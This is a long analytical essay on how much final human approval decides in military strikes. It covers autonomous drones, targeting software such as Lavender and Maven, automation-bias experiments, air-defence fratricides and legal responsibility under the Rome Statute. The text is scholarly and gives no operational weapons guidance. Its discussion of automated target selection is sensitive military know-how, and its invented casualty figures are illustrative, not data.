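Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, uses his own mistake to argue that a person should make the lethal decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

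This case comes closer to the trigger-pull model than any of the others. One man heard the reports, put them together and gave the order, all on the spot. But he depended on what others told him they had seen, and everything he heard supported the same conclusion.

Ramos argues that machines can compute but not judge, and that ground combat needs judgement because enemies hide among civilians and the same gesture can mean several things. The incident gives this argument little support, because human judgement failed even though an experienced leader had air support, good radios and trained observers. A machine with the same inputs would probably have fired too. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he wants it only to inform the decision.

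His example does show someone accepting responsibility immediately, which a machine couldn't do. That advantage is separate from making fewer mistakes, and a reader could accept it without accepting his claim about judgement.

He also thinks autonomous weapons may work in the air, where he considers targets easy to tell apart. The pilots over Iraq in 1994 had a clear daytime view of two helicopters and still misidentified them. An electronic system might have done better with the right codes, but its codes were wrong, and a weapon that relied on them could have made the same mistake without even a visual check.

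### A drone that chose within a gas station

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Software reportedly recognised the final target, as the two pilots had done in 1994. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. These sources believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a gas station, and that as it approaches, its software recognises a type of object it was trained to find, such as a propane tank, and the drone attacks it.

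The experts based this on several findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the fatal drone and the others in its group of about six sent no radio signals. The wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer. Its contents weren't encrypted, so the experts could view terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

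The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article, though reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed the account. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which is a narrower claim than that they were the first deaths from any autonomous weapon.

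If the account is correct, no one could call the drone back after launch, so the launch was the last point when a person could have stopped it. Nobody gave final approval for the attack on a particular tank, but the operators had already sent an explosive to a gas station, where people were likely to be. Which tank the software selected made little difference to anyone standing there.

The software's selection may have made no difference to the outcome. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. The selection would then explain the drone's path but not why those three people were within range when it exploded, which the human choice of place would do more to explain.

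As with the radar-homing missile, whether this counts as an autonomous attack depends on what "selecting a target" means. The software selected the tank, at a gas station that people had selected. Its choice would have mattered much more if operators had sent the drone to search a whole district for tanks, because it would then have determined which street the explosion was in.

### Strikes that someone called off

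In all these attacks, either the last person able to refuse went ahead or no one was able to refuse. A fair test of the claim about where outcomes are settled must also include cases in which someone stopped a prepared attack.

In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, US forces prepared to strike Iranian sites. President Trump wrote that he asked how many people would die, heard from a general that the answer was 150, and stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due. He said those deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Officials told *The New York Times* that planes were already in the air, which Trump denied.

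In either version, the analysts' work, the list of targets and the plans were the same before and after the president changed his mind, and one decision determined whether people died. This case is the most convincing support for the settlement claim. However, the president was far from the target and was not the last person in the chain. His decision also did not depend on a late change in the facts, since staff can estimate deaths at a military site well before an attack.

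The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported that in December 1998, officials had intelligence that Osama bin Laden was spending the night at a residence in Kandahar. The military prepared to fire cruise missiles, but President Clinton's senior advisers decided against the strike, partly because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing many bystanders. Some officials later regretted the lost opportunity.

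The public knows about these two cases because they involved presidents and had political consequences. A pilot who sees a bus on the road and returns without dropping his bombs may mention it at the debriefing, but such cases rarely lead to an inquiry.

### What investigations can show

This difference in publicity makes the final decision seem to matter less than it does. Suppose that planners send crews on 100 mistaken attacks, and the crews recognise the mistake and call off 90 of them. Investigators then examine the ten that went ahead. The final check failed in all ten, so someone who read only those reports might conclude that final checks are useless, although they prevented 90 of the 100 attacks.

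Earlier errors may look more important than they were, for a similar reason. Investigators who work backwards from two destroyed helicopters can find 130 errors, but many of the same errors must have been present on flights that landed safely. The helicopters had used the wrong code for a long time, for example. Investigators would need to compare the fatal flight with ordinary ones to find out how much each error raised the risk. Similarly, in the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 note looks decisive now, but at the time it was one of a great many remarks about sites that nobody was planning to attack.

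Investigators also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. A disciplinary inquiry tends to stop when it reaches a person the service can punish, which favours the idea that one person made one decision. An institution may equally prefer a long list of small failures, because then no individual has done anything terrible. The officials who described Minab as an accumulation of small decisions may be right, but they work for the organisation under investigation and spoke anonymously. The UN mission attributed awareness of the risk to the United States, but one cannot establish what a state knew at a given moment as one can for a person.

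Missing records are another problem. Anna Hehir, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that the US defence department could not say whether its forces had used artificial intelligence in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians. If a military staff doesn't log what its software proposed, investigators can't later work out how much the proposal influenced the attack.

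A single case can still refute a general claim. The Belgrade bombing shows that final approval doesn't always settle what an attack destroys, and the cancelled strike of 2019 shows that a late decision sometimes settles whether an attack happens. To estimate how often each of these occurs, researchers would need records of ordinary strikes, including those that crews refused or commanders cancelled, but armed forces seldom publish them.

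## How much the final human approval decides

On paper, a person who gives final approval to a strike can always refuse it. The effect of that power depends on how many wrong targets reach the person and how many of them he or she recognises. When software proposes the targets, both numbers depend partly on choices other people made earlier.

### An invented list of suspects

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in a region with 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 20,000 are fighters. (All figures here are invented.) Software scores every inhabitant and lists those above a threshold. With a low threshold, it finds 90 per cent of the fighters, or 18,000 people, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or 9,800 people. The list has 27,800 names, and 35 per cent of them are not fighters. With a higher threshold, the software finds 60 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.1 per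 cent of everyone else. That list has 12,980 names, and 7.6 per cent of them are not fighters.

Now suppose that a reviewer has to approve each name.

| Setting and review | Fighters on the list | Others on the list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, no review | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Strict, no review | 12,000 | 980 | 7.6% |
| Loose, reviewer removes half the errors | 18,000 | 4,900 | 21% |
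| Loose, reviewer removes 95% of the errors | 18,000 | 490 | 2.7% |
| Loose, reviewer crosses out every second name unread | 9,000 | 4,900 | 35% |

A reviewer at the looser setting has to remove 90 per cent of the errors to protect as many civilians as the stricter setting does with no reviewer. At that rate, 980 people remain wrongly listed either way. Whether the setting or the reviewer decides more therefore depends on how good real reviewers are, which is an empirical question.

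The stricter setting misses 6,000 fighters whom the looser one would have found. Careful review avoids missing them, but only if the reviewer can tell the two groups apart. The reviewer in the last row looks very independent because he or she rejects half of what the software proposes, yet the list is as unreliable as before. A high reported rejection rate therefore doesn't show that an army's officers review well.

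The setting also affects how much time reviewers have for each name. If 100 reviewers each work 40 hours, they have under nine minutes per name on the loose list and more than eighteen on the strict one.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Mary Cummings, the former fighter pilot whose 2019 article drew on the Belgrade bombing, had already warned about weak review in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She wrote that people tend not to look for information that contradicts a computer's answer, especially under time pressure. She advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had produced the effect in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a mostly reliable aid missed events that it failed to report,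 and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, and then received advice. People who knew least about artificial intelligence tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

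Soldiers might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Each participant saw ten aircraft, had seven or ten seconds for each, and gave a first answer based on the shape of the wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep the answer or change it.

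In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for practice scores, among other things. The adjustment matters because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the civilians averaged 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, while the cadets averaged 77 per cent.

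Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as a sign of algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. The figure probably overstates the problem, because they count advice as followed only when the answer changed. Their comparison covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, close to the 524 or so one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, four of nine conditions). In many of those rounds, the AI must have agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping the answer would then count as rejecting good advice.

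The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI system, so part of what people call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as good judgement, and outside a laboratory it would be, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Whoever writes the description of a system can therefore influence the approvals other people later give.

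The cadets' low error rate doesn't mean that a military reviewer would catch nine errors in ten. The cadets had formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, and they had a picture in front of them that could show whether the advice was right. An analyst who receives a name and a score may have neither. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), the psychologist Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested people who had to decide from memory. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire on it. A robot disagreed with them at random, and they reversed their decision in the majority of those cases. The samples and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that being able to check the advice matters at least as much as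 any general tendency to trust machines.

Research outside the military suggests that motivation matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the few other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias. This is encouraging, because targeting staff are experts with a great deal at stake, but none of the studies tested experts on a thousand cases with 86 seconds for each.

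More accurate software can make human review worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by the health researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the invented example, one name in thirteen on the strict list is wrong, and a reviewer could easily stop looking for errors. If that reviewer caught only 20 per cent of them, 784 civilians would stay on the list. An alert reviewer who removed 95 per cent of the errors from the loose list would leave 490. Alertness would have to drop a lot for the strict list to end up with more civilians on it, but the example shows that an army can't choose the software's setting and assume that the quality of review will stay the same.

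### Seconds to decide in air defence

Air defence crews have worked with automated targeting for decades. Ingvild Bode and the political scientist Tom Watts examined their record in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argue that automation has left operators with a minimal and impossible role, because they have little to do until something goes wrong and must then judge within seconds whether a complex system has made a mistake. Bode and Watts think operators can exercise real control only if they understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the wider situation, and can question what it proposes.

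On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code. Crew members, whose ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, told the captain that the aircraft was descending and had sent a military code. The captain approved the launch based on those reports, apparently without comparing them with the system's data. Kahn and colleagues describe the incident more simply, as a case of algorithm aversion in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

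On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew made the opposite mistake. Their system classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, and they fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms. They thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited. Withholding approval could therefore have prevented the deaths, but the crew's training gave them little reason to do so.

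Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, someone gave the final human approval without knowing it.

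The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to rely on their system's data, and the Patriot crews to rely less on theirs. Telling operators either to trust machines more or to trust them less would therefore have prevented one mistake and encouraged the other.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also noted in 2005 that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft during the invasion, since coalition aircraft flew up to 41,000 sorties and about 60 units were in the field. Even a tiny error rate would produce some false alarms, and a crew can only correct them one at a time. Bode and Watts studied disasters, so their cases don't show how often crews corrected false alarms.

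### Lavender

The most detailed claims about software that nominates people as targets concern Lavender, an Israeli military system. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the online magazines +972 and Local Call, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that about 10 per cent were wrong.

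If the officers are right, the reviewers could remove only one kind of error. A woman who had been given a fighter's old phone would come off the list, but a policeman, or a man who shared a fighter's name, would stay on it. At 20 seconds each, a single reviewer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers also said the number of suspects kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Whoever set the definition and the threshold would then probably have decided more about who was targeted than the reviewers did.

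The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

People outside the Israeli military disagree as well. Hehir treats it as established that operators in Gaza took only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think this part of the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required before a strike. On their reading, commanders decided a good deal when they set that standard. The individual review could have decided much only on the military's own account, and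 outsiders would need the military's records of rejected names to test whether it did.

### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

Project Maven began as software for labelling drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen and helps staff turn a detection into a proposed strike. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone images, and users can confirm or correct the labels. These users usually don't give the final approval, since a commander still has to approve the attack. But if nobody looks at the original image again, confirming the label is the last check on what the object is.

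Admiral Cooper, the US Centcom commander, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name any system. His statement may be accurate and still reveal little about the quality of those decisions. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes this criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" in *The End of the Loop* (2026), objecting that the phrase sets no minimum standard for what the human contributes and directs attention away from people's work at earlier stages.

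Testimony from users is less reassuring. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, described an army artillery targeter to GZERO Media (2026). He was sceptical of Maven at first, came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and it doesn't show that the targets were wrong, because someone who checks good proposals will accept most of them. It is more serious that he couldn't see the reasons, because without them he would have had no way to recognise a bad proposal.

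In another case Manson reports, the software may have started the decision. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

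Most of the published numbers measure speed. Before the Iran war, a US Army corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. GZERO Media reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. During the war, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

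If Maven was working anywhere near its capacity, fewer than one in ten of the targets it processed led to a strike. Officers may have carefully reviewed and rejected the rest, or there may have been too few aircraft and missiles to strike them. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax.

The pace of strikes alone doesn't show how carefully each target was reviewed, though commentators often try to infer it that way. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This assumes that the army makes its decisions one after another, on the day of the strike. If 50 reviewers each worked ten hours on the same 1,000 targets, they would have half an hour for each, and planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets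 long before. The calculation does give reason to worry about commanders at the top, who can't split their own decisions among 50 people.

Accuracy figures are harder to find and less reliable. *The world this wiki*, a set of personal notes that cites Manson's book, says that the success rate of models dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of jungle instead of dust. If that is roughly true, a reviewer who learned to trust the software in Afghanistan would trust it far too much in the Philippines.

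Shabibi, in an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven came into use there in December 2017. He found no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against the claim that such software makes strikes safer, but it doesn't show that the software caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased the harm with or without Maven.

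Researchers could separate the two causes if they knew which strikes had used the software, but even the Pentagon may not know. Airwars reports that the Pentagon could not say whether its forces had used AI in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, even though Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, had said publicly in the month of the strikes that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The US military has since admitted that the strikes caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

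A reviewer who considers one target at a time also has no say over how many there are. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the former US official Steven Feldstein says that armed forces use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory. Hehir notes that armed forces weigh civilian harm strike by strike, so a thousand strikes could each be lawful and together kill thousands of people. Even if every approval were careful and correct, no reviewer would have decided on that total.

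### Whether better review can restore judgement

Defenders of these systems think people can review well at high speed. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour because staff can assign tasks and validate the software's labels. This shows that staff have the opportunity to check, but not that they use it. The cadets provide better evidence, because they resisted most of the wrong advice they received, even with only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this but say they can't prove it, since the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways.

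The design of the task may matter more than urging people to be careful. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective remedies get people to examine the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much effort, can increase misplaced trust. Analysts could be shown the picture and give their own judgement before seeing the software's label, which was the order of events at West Point. That would sacrifice some of the speed for which armies buy the software.

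Some of the time saved could go back into checking. US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that analysts must know when to question the machine. She also reports a general's estimate that AI cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Air Force used this faster link to warn crews about threats to their aircraft. A pilot could also learn through it that a bus had stopped beside the target, which would make a late refusal more useful than before.

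The article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to test every recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic objections. It concedes that software can also determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved. The idea is plausible, but the article reports no trial of it. A second program trained on the same mislabelled pictures might also fail to catch the first one's mistakes.

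Another answer is to rely less on the final approval. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli compares the 2026 campaign with the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The lead bomber pilot over Fordow did not choose the target, the weapon or the number of bombs, because planners had settled and tested these choices beforehand. Oktenli regards this as good practice. He wants every operation to include a check, open to later inspection, in which someone confirms that the data are current. He admits that a few sites under years of surveillance are an easier problem than thousands of targets. His claim that haste removed such a check before the Minab strike goes further than the public evidence.

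In Oktenli's argument, refusing a strike late in the process still has a use. In NATO operations, a member country can hold a "red card", the right to keep its forces out of a strike that breaks its national rules. Its representative needs time to see the proposed target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If the whole cycle takes seconds, he writes, the country may still have the formal right but no chance to use it.

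Armed forces could measure how much their own reviewers decide by adapting a test already used in airport security. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors count how many the screeners notice. During an exercise, a targeting staff could add known mistakes to its queue, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and vary the review time, the display and the threshold. The staff could then record the share of mistakes that reviewers caught and the share of genuine targets they rejected, which would replace the figures assumed in the invented example.

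## Who can be held responsible when many take part

Someone can accept that a strike results from many decisions, or from a whole arrangement of people and machines, and still want to keep the single-decision premise for a practical reason. When an attack kills the wrong people, their families and the courts need someone to answer for it. This objection to both critiques has five steps:

1. When an attack wrongly kills people, someone must be able to answer for it.
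2. A person can answer for a killing only if he or she made the decision to kill.
3. If the decision was spread over many people, or over people and machines, no one person made it.
4. So if either critique is right, nobody can answer for a wrongful strike.
5. Armed forces and courts should therefore go on treating each strike as one person's decision, even if that simplifies what happened.

Step 4 describes what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines this as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

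The opening premise is too strong if it means that every wrongful death must have a culprit. A well-maintained missile may go astray because of a fault that nobody could have found. But the objection needs only a weaker premise, that armed forces shouldn't organise attacks in ways that leave nobody answerable for foreseeable mistakes. Few people in the debate would deny that. The claim that only the person who decides on a killing can answer for it is easier to attack, because people also answer for what they order, help with or fail to prevent. How far a court or an investigator can hold people responsible on those grounds depends on what each person knew.

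### A strike on a drilling truck

Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers that its enemy mounts on trucks. (The case is invented.) Four people matter:

- *The supplier's engineer* has tested the software that recognises launchers. In one case in twenty, it mistakes a truck-mounted drilling rig for a launcher. She reports this in an annex to the manual, and the army's purchasing office files it.
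- *The analyst* proposes a search of a valley from which the enemy has fired rockets. He has a note that a charity is drilling wells there, but he doesn't know that the software confuses the two kinds of truck.
- *The commander* approves the search. A munition will circle over the valley from noon to two o'clock and attack any launcher it recognises. To save time, he has cancelled the usual check on where aid workers are. He knows about neither the wells nor the confusion.
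- *The operator* enters the area and the hours and launches the munition. Nobody can recall it.

The munition attacks a drilling truck and kills three well-diggers. Nobody had read both the engineer's annex and the analyst's note, which together would have made the danger clear.

### What criminal law requires

The Rome Statute (1998) gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over individuals, not armies or companies. Article 25 lists the ways a person can take part in a crime. He can commit it alone, jointly with others or through another person, even an innocent one. He can also order it or induce someone else to commit it, so a general who orders a massacre is guilty even if he fires no shot. Finally, he can help, if his purpose is to facilitate the crime, or contribute to a group that has a common criminal purpose. The treaty therefore allows for a crime to have more than one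 decider.

The difficulty comes from Article 30, which requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the attacker must intend civilians to be the object of the attack.

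None of the four people involved in the valley strike intended that. The engineer knew about the confusion but had never heard of the valley, and the analyst knew about the wells but not about the confusion. The law does not add their knowledge together, though some national courts have done so for companies. In 1987, an American appeals court allowed a jury to convict a bank by combining what its employees knew. The International Criminal Court can't do the same, because the combined knowledge would belong to the organisation, which the court has no power to try.

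Even a commander who had both facts might lack the required state of mind. If five drilling trucks were working in the valley and the munition had a one-in-twenty chance of mistaking each one for a target, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 23 per cent. A commander who went ahead would know that the risk was serious, but not that deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, notes that customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness, the conscious taking of such a risk, where the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. This difference matters in cases like the Minab school, where UN investigators accused the United States of recklessness. Heller adds that an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, excludes guilt under either standard.

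Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for commanders, but it doesn't help when knowledge is scattered. It makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them, and he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" can cover a commander who was merely careless. But his forces must have committed a crime, and in the valley they made a mistake. As Heller points out, if nobody under the commander had the required state of mind, there is no crime for which he could be responsible.

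Heller still thinks that having many participants can make it easier to find someone guilty, because only one of them needs to have the required knowledge. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

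The Rome Statute makes that harder than he suggests. A helper must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who keeps quiet about a defect usually has some other purpose, such as keeping the contract. If the officer committed no crime, it is also unclear what crime the programmer aided. A prosecutor could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through the innocent officer, but would then have to prove that the programmer intended an attack on people who weren't lawful targets.

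Many national military codes also punish neglect of duty, which doesn't require proof of intent, but convictions can still be rare. After the loss of the two Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994, the Air Force court-martialled one officer from the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no court could convict anyone who took part. Under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute, the rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible when its conduct breaches one of its obligations. What soldiers do on duty counts as the state's conduct, even when they exceed their orders.

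This changes the result in the valley. The purchasing office had the annex and the intelligence staff had the note, so the army had both facts, although no single member did. A claimant could argue that the law of war required the army to compare them, because doing so was a feasible precaution. The state could reply that no army can compare every annex with every note. It might sometimes be right, since the duty to take feasible precautions doesn't make every mistake unlawful, but that reply would be hard to sustain here because the check on aid workers was cancelled.

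After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The families didn't need to show which crew member had made the decisive mistake. But the money came from taxpayers, so the settlement gave the people who run such ships little personal reason to be more careful. Most victims of air strikes also have no court to go to, because a state can usually sue another only if both have accepted a court's jurisdiction.

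The state can therefore be held responsible for some strikes that no individual decided on, which refutes step 4 as it stands. This will not satisfy someone who wants a particular person held responsible.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. He considered two common responses. One is to blame whoever is at the top, although that person may have had no way of knowing what went wrong. The other is to blame everyone, or the organisation as a whole, which fails to distinguish the official who warned against a policy from the one who pushed it through.

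Thompson preferred to judge each official separately. An official is responsible to the extent that he or she helped to cause the outcome, or failed to prevent it, and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official can't escape blame by arguing that someone else would have done the same. Ignorance doesn't excuse an official who should have expected mistakes of that general kind.

The commander in the valley did not know that the software confused drilling trucks with launchers. But anyone who cancels a check on where aid workers are should expect that an attack may hit some of them, even without knowing how it would happen. On Thompson's account, he bears a good deal of responsibility for the three deaths. So does the engineer's company if it disclosed a dangerous defect in an annex it expected nobody to read. The analyst had a relevant fact and could have passed it on, though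 he had some reason to think the usual check would catch it. The operator had the least opportunity to learn any of this.

People can be responsible for a decision even if no one person made it. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity divided among the people who take part. If two people each leave a gate open when either could have closed it, both may be fully to blame for the lost cattle.

Thompson's method suits the process view but is harder to apply to the sociotechnical view. In the Uruzgan strike, for instance, someone who judged the participants one at a time might find only small faults. Much of the responsibility would then lie with whoever set up a system in which small faults could add up.

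### Blame for the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when people insist on finding a culprit for a failure in a complex automated system, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the system's reputation.

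Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, so water drained out. Other valves should have let in more water, but someone had left them shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

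The operators' mistake made the accident much worse. But managers had known for weeks that the clogged part of the system was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also been told to cut corners when testing valves. Newspapers nevertheless reported that the main cause was human error, by which they meant error by the people in the control room.

Elish also mentions the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures, but nobody was criminally charged over them.

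In the valley, the operator is the likely crumple zone. His name is on the launch record, and he could have refused to launch, although he had no reason to. If the army treated the launch as the one decision that mattered, it could punish him and keep the software, the filing system and the habit of cancelling checks. The most serious problem with step 5 is that a simplification adopted so that someone can be blamed may direct the blame at the wrong person and leave the causes in place.

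A defender of the premise could reasonably reply that societies often make one person answer for others' work, as when a captain answers for a ship. This can be fair if the person accepts the role beforehand and has enough authority, information and time to carry it out. But that person would then be responsible because they were put in charge, and nobody would have to pretend that they had decided everything.

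Elish's idea also limits the sociotechnical view. She writes that responsibility may be *misattributed* to someone who had limited control. That makes sense only if one can compare how much control different people had, so anyone who uses her concept has to accept that individuals can still bear some blame for what a whole arrangement does.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. They extend this theory to machines and identify two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

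*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The commander in the valley had a reason not to kill well-diggers. The munition didn't change its behaviour when a well-digger's truck appeared, so it failed to track that reason.

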